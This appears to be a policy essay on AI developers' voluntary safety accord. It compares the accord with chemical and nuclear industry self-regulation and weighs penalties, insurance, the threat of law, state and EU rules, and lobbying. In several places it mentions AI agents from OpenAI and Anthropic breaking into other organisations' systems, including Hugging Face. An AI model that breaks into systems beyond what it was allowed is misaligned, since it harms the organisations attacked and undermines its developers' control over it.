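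The published study covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to more than three years of that decline. The method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't transfer cleaner techniques from its plants in New Jersey to those in Louisiana. If it does, the estimate would include some of that improvement as an effect of Responsible Care, and the true increase in pollution would be larger.

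The record on accidents looks better. Estimates for the same years suggest that members had 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas the company can often ignore a slow release of solvent. A skipped test for biological-weapons risks is more like the solvent release, because outsiders can't see it and usually nothing bad will follow.

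### Why weak schemes attract the wrong members

King and Lenox interpret Responsible Care's disproportionate share of heavy polluters as adverse selection. A health insurer that can't tell sick customers from healthy ones attracts too many of the sick, and an industry scheme has the same problem when it can't tell careful companies from careless ones.

Suppose a scheme's good name is worth $4 million to a careful company and $6 million to a careless one, which has more to hide. Following the rules costs the careful company $1 million, because it already does most of what they require, and costs the careless one $8 million. If the scheme checks its members, the careful company gains $3 million by joining, while the careless one would lose $2 million and so stays out. If nobody checks, the careless company can join, ignore the rules and gain $6 million, twice as much as the careful company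 that the scheme was meant for.

Weak checks also cause moral hazard, where companies take less care because something else protects them. Campaigners and regulators may leave a company alone once it joins a scheme, and the company may then spend less on safety. After an accident, it can point to its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving Responsible Care or that dirty ones were rushing to join, although in theory careful companies should eventually leave a scheme full of careless ones. A scheme with a poor membership can apparently last for years, so a government can't infer from an association's survival that its members keep the rules.

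Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, explain what would make a company join such a scheme and comply. They treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose members benefit from using the club's name. Only members can use the name, and one member's use doesn't leave less for the others. Their main obligation in return is to do more than the law requires, which gives everybody cleaner air. Customers, investors and regulators reward members because the name identifies them as careful.

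A club of this kind needs standards and what Potoski and Prakash call "swords": outside audits, publication of results and sanctions. Stricter standards make the name more valuable but attract fewer companies. A larger membership makes the name better known, up to a point, but if every company belongs, the name no longer helps anyone pick out the careful ones.

A government wants every AI developer that could build a dangerous model to follow the rules, but a club that includes all of them can't offer much of a reputation for being better than the rest. An association that wants wide membership and real discipline therefore has to control some other benefit that it can give to members and take away from those that break the rules. The Frontier Model Forum has its exchange of threat information, but non-members can also earn goodwill at the White House, as xAI showed by signing the Accord.

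Potoski and Prakash also say that some members break the rules because they gain from it, some because they never accepted the norm, and some because they lack the skill or information to comply. Each reason calls for a different response. When OpenAI's on-call staff misread a security alert in June 2026, better training might have prevented the error, and a fine might only have made them slower to report it. But training won't help when a developer skips a test to beat a rival to market.

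### Outside certification

Criticism from academics helped to change Responsible Care. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King said that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in the programme's reform. When the findings drew new attention in 2002, Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the association's reply that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, all members needed third-party certification.

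Two studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification, although it seemed to provide the missing enforcement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, but accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

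One likely reason is that certifiers checked companies' systems rather than their results. If a code requires a system for reducing waste, a company with a good system on paper can pass its audit even if its waste stays the same. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured smoke against a legal limit and sent the readings to a regulator. The Accord's auditors will be closer to the chemical certifiers, since they assess whether a company's controls operate as the company intends.

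Quality Digest reported that 87% of the Responsible Care programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. For the other three-quarters, certifiers were checking things that companies had to do anyway.

### How the nuclear utilities inspected each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened at one company's plant, but it damaged the prospects of every utility with a reactor. Joseph Rees called his study of the aftermath *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because each utility's future depended on the worst operator in the country. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States joined.

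Roughly every two years, the institute sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to inspect each plant. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work, reading maintenance records and interviewing staff. The visitors know what a well-run control room looks like because many of them work in one. The plant's managers get a detailed report and have to explain how they will fix each problem.

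The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the rating confidential except at an annual meeting of all the utilities' chief executives, where it shows them how each company's plants have done. An executive with a poor rating has to sit through this in front of the people whose opinion he probably values most.

The chemical makers also used embarrassment. Their association held thousands of meetings a year and considered peer pressure its most effective tool. But its members assessed themselves, while INPO's ratings came from people who had been inside the plant. An executive from a badly run chemical company could therefore come to a meeting with a respectable report that he had signed himself.

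Poor ratings also cost money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law adds to the utilities' financial interest in each other's safety by making every reactor operator contribute if an accident at any plant causes public damage beyond the owner's liability cover.

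If none of this works, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox, by 2000 the institute had twice revealed its assessment of a member to the commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Because members know the institute can report them, it doesn't need to do so often.

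Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. American reactors did become much more reliable in the years he studied, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the institute. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time. Researchers then have no comparison group of non-members like the one they had for Responsible Care.

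The method has also failed. In March 1987, the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, as Rees recounts, but the confidential ratings and the annual embarrassment weren't enough to make the owner, its most stubborn member, fix the problems. INPO's harshest intervention came only after the commission had acted, when it sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives left in 1988.

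In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid, leaving a thin lining to hold back the pressurised coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO, which visited the plant regularly, nor the commission, which had inspectors stationed there, stopped it.

Critics also objected to the secrecy. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign founded by Ralph Nader's Public Citizen, sued to obtain INPO reports that the commission held. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold them, because the institute had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. Operators probably talk more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. But people who live near a reactor have to trust that somebody with access to the ratings will act on them. This arrangement is reasonable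 when a regulator can see the ratings and act on them, because otherwise the public would have only the industry's word.

King and Lenox suggest from the two cases that sanctions may have to come from "informed outsiders". Outsiders are less likely than fellow members to go easy on a violator or to use a penalty to hurt a competitor, but they need enough access to know who deserves a penalty.

### Penalties for an AI developer

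AI developers have begun to build an inspection system like the nuclear industry's. Evaluators are working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and external auditors are due at all six Accord signatories by 31 December 2026. The penalties are much less developed.

| Possible penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum | No published procedure |
| Loss of shared threat information | Members already choose what to send, but no published rule cuts off a cheat |
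| Ratings compared before fellow chief executives | Does not exist |
| Public naming | Some evaluators can publish criticism, but no association has this job |
| Higher premiums or loss of insurance | A mandate for catastrophic risks is a proposal |
| Loss of customers under their contracts | Open to any customer, but no common certificate to rely on |
| Refusal of computing power | A proposal |

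Expulsion would hurt the Forum as well as the offender. If its six members pay equal dues, the Forum would lose a sixth of its revenue, along with any influence over the company it had judged least trustworthy. The chemical association had about 180 members and could have lost one more easily, but it expelled nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still taking part in the Forum's work in November, months after their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The Forum has so few rules that it isn't clear either company had broken one.

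Cutting a developer off from shared information has a more serious drawback. If a company that skips tests also stops hearing about new jailbreaks, its models become easier to misuse, and most of the people put at risk will have had no part in the breach. An association could instead withhold things that are useful but not urgent, such as joint research or early drafts of technical standards. This would be a weaker penalty, but it would put the public at less risk.

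Showing all six companies' results side by side to their chief executives would be cheap and fairly easy to arrange, since the Accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly. But someone would first have to test the companies on the same questions. Each company now negotiates a different scope with its evaluators, so a weak result might only mean that the company allowed a harder examination. Executives who compete for the same customers may also be more pleased than worried by a rival's poor rating.

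Developers don't have to agree among themselves to name a rule-breaker publicly if an evaluator can publish without their permission. METR did so in May 2026, when it criticised Anthropic's risk report. The penalty then depends on how readers respond. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, and it still took in $16.8 billion that quarter. Its revenue might have been higher otherwise, but customers plainly didn't desert it.

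Individual customers could do more through their contracts. A bank might insist on seeing a developer's audit and reserve the right to leave without paying if the developer breaks a safety promise. In the earlier example, a company that was caught lost 2 in every later period, and losing a few customers could easily cost it that much. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so each customer would have to negotiate for access.

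The bank's interest also differs from the public's. It would care a great deal about a model that breaks into computer systems, since its own could be attacked. It has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger grow a virus, because that doesn't make the model less useful for banking. Potoski and Prakash warn that the people who are supposed to reward responsible companies may not do so, and this seems quite likely when the dangers fall mostly on third parties.

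Companies that rent out computing power could impose the harshest penalty by cutting off a member, because a developer without chips or data centres can't train its next model or run its current one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for these companies to check customers' identities, keep records and act as enforcers. But some of these companies compete with the developers they would be punishing, and an agreement among rivals to cut one off could be an illegal group boycott.

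### An insurer at the centre

Insurance could make what a developer pays depend on inspections, as it does for nuclear plants. Trout proposes a law requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would prefer one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. It would inspect developers, set their premiums according to risk, fund safety research and refuse to cover a company that ignored its conditions. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it didn't fund his research.

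Liability alone may not make developers careful enough, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident does $500 billion of damage and the company is worth $100 billion, its owners have no financial reason to worry about the other $400 billion. An insurer that has to pay part of that amount has a reason to worry about it, and can charge the company for the risk before anything goes wrong.

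But insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. Trout thinks an insurer's monitoring is most likely to outweigh this moral hazard for catastrophes that hurt people other than the product's buyers, because buyers put little pressure on the company to prevent them and managers tend to underestimate rare disasters.

Critics of the idea have seen insurers underprice risks to win market share, encourage box-ticking and help clients hide information. A single insurer has no reason to underprice for market share, because developers can't switch to a more lenient one. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, because it would then be paying premiums to itself and setting its own conditions.

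Suppose a developer pays a premium of 10 per period and a bad inspection raises it by a fifth. The developer then loses 2 per period. As in the earlier example, that loss would be worth 18 today if it lasted forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. But an insurer would normally drop the surcharge once the developer had fixed the problem. If that takes three periods, the surcharge costs only 4.9 in today's terms, so a breach worth 10 is still profitable. A surcharge of this size encourages quick repairs, but it won't stop a developer from cutting a corner once to launch first.

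If the law required developers to have insurance to run a frontier model, an insurer could stop a company's business by cancelling its policy, which none of the existing associations can do. That power would come from the legislature, so an insurance mandate is a form of regulation carried out through an industry body. Without the mandate, a developer that disliked its insurer's demands could go uninsured.

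A mutual would also give the other developers a direct financial stake in a rival's conduct. If six equal members had to cover a claim of 60, each would pay 10, so the five that had done nothing wrong would pay 50 between them. They would still prefer to leave the policing to someone else, but the insurer would employ people to do it. But the insured companies would choose the insurer's board, much as they choose the Forum's, and they might vote for low premiums and lenient inspections, particularly in years without a large claim.

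Setting the premium would also be difficult, because insurers have centuries of data on fires but none on AI catastrophes. Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from either, but engineers could at least calculate how a reactor might fail. A mutual of six companies also couldn't pay for the worst disasters that AI executives describe, so its premiums would tend not to account for them.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

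For decades, American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by state regulators. A plant in Georgia lost no customers when one in Pennsylvania ran better, so it could send its best engineers to help inspect the other plant and share everything they knew. OpenAI and Google, however, compete for the same customers. An engineer from one who spent two weeks inspecting the other would learn things worth far more than the inspection, so AI developers will probably have to rely on evaluators from outside the industry.

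Competition doesn't necessarily destroy such an arrangement once it exists. INPO survived after many states opened electricity generation to competition in the late 1990s, but by then it had nearly twenty years of practice, and the insurer and the federal regulator were still in place. The AI developers would have to set up their arrangement while already competing with one another.

The utilities also had good reason to think that one more bad accident might finish the whole industry. An AI disaster could do the same to AI developers, which would give each of them a strong interest in how its rivals behave. But after a smaller failure, such as a scandal caused by one company's model, customers who still need a model may switch to a competitor, which would then gain from the lapse it was supposed to help prevent.

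Reactors are also easier to track than AI models. The government knew where every reactor was, and nobody could copy a plant and run it in another country. An AI developer's rivals include Chinese companies that belong to neither the Forum nor the Accord, and people who download an open-weight model can change it without joining either.

A utility had no practical way to escape a bad rating, because leaving INPO would put its insurance at risk and it would still need a federal licence to run its reactor. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so a developer that objects to a penalty can resign from the Forum and keep selling the same model.

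## Whether the threat of law is strong enough to hold a coalition together

Frontier developers have no federal licence to lose, so the closest substitute is the threat of a law if they fail to police themselves. In the earlier example of six companies, the fourth member stayed in the coalition only if leaving would raise the chance of a law by at least 60 percentage points. That figure is the cost of complying (3) divided by the cost of the law (5), so a harsher law can deter a company from leaving with a smaller rise in its likelihood. If the law would cost each company 15, a rise of 20 points would be enough. If the law only repeated the voluntary rule, at a cost of 3, the company would stay only if leaving took the law from having no chance to being certain.

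The threat of a law can therefore fail to hold a coalition together even when the law looks likely, because the law may be too mild for companies to fear or may pass whatever they do.

### How much companies do to forestall a law

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure behind industry self-regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how this threat works. In the model, a few identical companies first decide how far to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for a stricter law, which means paying to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they do, the companies lobby against them, and the two sides' lobbying determines the legal standard.

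Because campaigning for a law is expensive, companies can prevent a campaign by offering less than the law would require. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and winning it would cost 4. Voluntary cuts worth 6 are then enough to keep the public from campaigning. If the cost of a campaign falls to 1, the companies have to offer 9. If a campaign costs more than 10, nobody starts one and the companies do nothing. Cheaper campaigning therefore increases self-regulation only up to a point. When campaigning is very cheap, the companies may decide that preventing the law costs too much, make no voluntary cuts, and fight the law instead.

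In a 1998 working version, Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals. A 1986 law made American factories report their releases from 1987, and the public saw the first figures in June 1989, which made campaigning easier. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although, according to the paper, no regulation required this. The researchers measured the threat of law in each state by membership per head of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution may affect where environmentalists live, they used membership as predicted from other state characteristics, such as education and voting. States with more predicted members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. Over the period, release rates converged in every state except Montana.

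The results fit the theory, but they don't separate the threat of law from other pressures. Environmental groups can also embarrass a company in the local newspaper, and there are no figures from before 1987 for comparison. Maxwell and colleagues also cite a voluntary federal programme, announced in 1991, that asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals. Releases of these fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other reported chemicals. They suggest that the programme signalled a greater threat of federal regulation. However, two of the 17, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, were already being phased out under rules to protect the ozone layer.

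Critics of self-regulation worry that companies do just enough to prevent a better law. Under certain conditions in the model, the public still ends up better off than if it had fought for a law, because it saves the cost of the fight and the companies' voluntary cuts raise the standard it could win by fighting. But the model also implies that lobbying produces weaker laws than society needs, because millions of consumers free ride on each other's campaigning while a few companies organise easily. Voluntary cuts can leave standards even further below what society needs.

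The favourable answer also depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for AI. Maxwell and colleagues treat voluntary cuts as binding, as when a company builds cleaner equipment into its factory. A developer can undo a safety policy by publishing a new version, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. If the public gives up its campaign in return for promises that companies later withdraw, it has to pay for a second campaign. Companies can also use existing promises to argue against new rules. The paper cites a report that Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant at Bhopal, used Responsible Care to justify refusing stricter environmental practices.

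AI companies have made promises when the pressure was high. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that the White House commitments of 2023 followed several hearings in Congress. The Accord followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents and, as PYMNTS noted, louder calls for regulation from inside and outside the industry. This timing is consistent with companies trying to forestall a law, though executives might instead have signed because they were alarmed about the dangers of AI.

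### Which promises to self-police companies keep

It is easier to get a company to sign a commitment than to get it to comply. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied industrial plants subject to the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under a federal policy, a plant could report its own violations and commit to policing itself in return for lower penalties. The study examined whether plants that made this commitment improved their compliance.

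Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when the plants had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, which is a problem for a government that hopes self-regulation will reform the worst companies.

The result on explicit threats seems to contradict the idea that companies behave best when they fear the law. This is possibly because a company that signs to escape a particular penalty gets what it wants by signing, whereas regular inspections give it a reason to keep complying. If so, a government should pay less attention to how much companies fear a penalty when they sign and more to whether officials will be inspecting them a year later.

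Federal air regulators had inspectors, emission limits and the power to fine. AI developers in the United States face no equivalent federal regulator. The threat of law may have been strong enough to produce the Accord, but most of the conditions that Short and Toffel associate with compliance are missing. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

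### The threat from Washington

President Trump has described the approach behind the Accord as "self-policing". According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord says only that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time". It names no date or event, such as a missed audit, that would lead to legislation, so the companies don't know which failure, if any, would lead the government to regulate them.

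Trump also seems unlikely to carry out such a threat, because a president who thinks the warnings about AI are exaggerated has little reason to punish companies for ignoring them. In September he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Huang thanked him for "seeing through" the warnings, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

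On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials told to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Accord's signatories are supposed to have minimum internal standards. The Force could use the report to assess those standards and name the failures that would justify a law. That would give the companies a clearer reason to keep their word, but the Force's task is broad enough that it could equally well publish a general survey.

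The threat of legislation from Congress has grown. In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents.

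Even so, the Democrats can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. They also disagree about which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

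From January, however, House committees can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Such investigations would raise the chance of catching a company that breaks its promises more than they would raise the fine, and they could affect companies' behaviour long before a law passes.

The leading House bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Crowell & Moring says it contains many of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. That makes the bill easier for the companies to accept, but also a weak threat. A company that already follows the Accord would lose little if Congress enacted something similar, and one that doesn't might avoid the expense for several years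 by waiting for the law.

The business group Leadership Now Project has proposed harsher rules, including mandatory incident reports, legal liability and a government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Companies have more reason to keep a voluntary promise if breaking it makes a law like this more likely. But lawmakers would have to say in advance that they would not pass the law if the promise worked, and a new majority that has just won an election partly on AI may not want to.

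### Attempts to override state law

While Congress has debated, the administration has tried to remove the laws that states have passed. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump's Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

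In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The executive order, the White House's legislative framework and the commission's draft statement are not statutes, so they leave the states' laws in place.

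Federal opposition can discourage states from regulating AI. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving notice.

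Fiefia's experience also shows the limits of this pressure. He defeated a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back. A company betting that the White House can stop states from passing laws would have to expect its pressure to work in many states, after elections in which Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30.

Pre-emption also changes the companies' incentives, because they would benefit from a federal law that replaced several stricter state laws. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas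 where state law could most usefully support the Accord.

In November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let more protective state laws stand. Her revision would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Under a federal minimum, companies that broke their promises would still risk stricter state laws, whereas the original clause could protect them from those laws nationwide in return for duties they had largely accepted already.

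At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, defended a single national standard, arguing that inconsistent rules cost small companies most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia replied that a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as fraud and children's safety with the states. That division seems sensible once federal rules exist, but until then, overriding state law on catastrophic risks would remove the only American rules aimed at them.

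### What the states already require

California's frontier law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty if a developer skipped an outside check for biological-weapons risks that its framework had promised, but this part of the law doesn't itself require such a check. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

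The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size hardly affect a decision to launch a major model, though companies may still fear a lawsuit because it brings publicity and lets lawyers demand internal documents.

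Illinois's SB 315 goes further on detection by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. The Accord also promises outside auditors, but resigning from a group doesn't exempt a company from Illinois's law. California has since added a process for validating AI auditors.

These laws apply whether the Accord succeeds or fails, so they aren't the kind of threat the coalition example assumes. But they do make the voluntary promise cheaper to keep. If a developer will have to pay for audits under Illinois law anyway, the Accord adds less to its costs. Suppose the extra cost of complying falls from 3 to 1. The fourth company in the example will then stay if its departure raises the chance of a further law by only 20 percentage points, instead of 60.

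### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $67 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, the maximum fine is about $2 billion, which is 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

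The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes in more detail how companies can meet these duties. A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, and the European Commission can take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show by other means that it meets the same duties.

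Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that stays out of a purely voluntary promise such as the Accord avoids both the obligations and the paperwork, but Meta still had obligations in Europe after it refused to sign. This reduces free riding, because companies outside the code still bear some of the cost of compliance.

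A developer that released a model in Europe without checking whether it could help with biological weapons would therefore risk legal consequences as well as its reputation, and the Commission could demand the test records. It is less clear whether the law covers models that a company uses only internally, because the law's duties mainly concern models placed on the European market. It might not have covered the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission has also had its powers for only four months, and companies will judge the threat by how it uses them.

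In Britain, the threat of law has become less convincing. Labour won office in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. After such a long delay, though, companies have little reason to expect a bill soon.

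### What the companies ask for and what they pay for

Companies can also try to make a law less likely, and their political activity is some evidence of what they want. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, which supports light national regulation and is a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic and Amodei, supports stricter rules.

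NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the following figures for the two networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million to defeat him | $15 million to support him |

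Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future has a better overall record in large part because many of the candidates it chose held safe seats. Its money helped less in harder contests. For example, it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs changed tactics as they met a backlash from both parties.

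OpenAI's request and Brockman's donations are compatible if OpenAI wants a national law mainly to get rid of state laws. Leading the Future also favours a national framework, and it spent heavily against the legislator who wrote a state law. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and a year later signed SB 53, which doesn't require outside audits. On this reading, OpenAI has little to lose by calling for federal rules while Congress can't agree on any, and doing so helps to discredit existing state rules.

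The more generous reading is that OpenAI has changed its mind. It made the call after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it then shelved a model. A company that wants to slow down but fears that its rivals won't has a good reason to ask for a law that binds them all. Brockman's donations are also his own, not the company's. In September, the month of OpenAI's call, he backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the New York Times. He may have acted out of conviction or because the network had become unpopular.

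OpenAI's response to Trahan's revised bill is one way to tell these readings apart. If the company mainly wants binding safety rules, it should be able to support a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. If it supports only the version that overrides them, the critics' explanation becomes more convincing.

Anthropic's spending matches its public position more closely. It endorsed SB 53, and it told Newsom in 2024 that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But a law could also help Anthropic commercially by making rivals pay for precautions Anthropic already takes. Either way, Anthropic has little reason to keep a promise just to avoid a law, so the threat of one matters much more for keeping its rivals to their promises.

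Trade groups also do some of the companies' lobbying. In May 2026, CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. A company can therefore sign a safety accord in its own name while an association it helps fund opposes binding rules.

Lobbying against a law can be cheaper for a company than keeping a promise. If a law would cost the company $1 billion, and $50 million of political spending cut the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the company's expected cost would fall by $100 million, twice what it spent. The midterms suggest that such spending has become less reliable. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and visible industry support may lose a candidate more votes than the money wins.

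### Whether to wait, and whether national law is enough

The administration's case against early regulation rests largely on leadership in AI. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Supporters can add that officials don't yet know which precautions work, so detailed rules might force companies to spend money on the wrong ones. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much adoption would speed up.

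Schuett and colleagues accept that the risks are poorly understood, that specific rules can quickly become outdated and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, but they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's. They therefore recommend that governments start by making broad safety principles mandatory, supervise closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. Governments may know too little at first to prescribe an exact test for biological-weapons risks, but that is a weak reason not to require some test.

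Senator Bernie Sanders considers national measures insufficient too. He has called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", CNA reported. An American law would not bind a Chinese developer that trains its model at home, and the EU's law applies to that developer mainly when it enters the European market. If American companies slowed down alone, their foreign rivals could catch up.

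The administration cites the same rivalry as a reason to limit regulation. Both positions make more sense for a pacing agreement than for basic safety tests. A national rule that stops one developer from releasing a dangerous model prevents the harm that model would have done, even if developers elsewhere can still release theirs. International rules would cover more of the danger, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has joined even the Paris declaration, so a company deciding this winter whether to keep the Accord has little reason to fear a binding treaty.

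## Putting a self-regulator under public supervision

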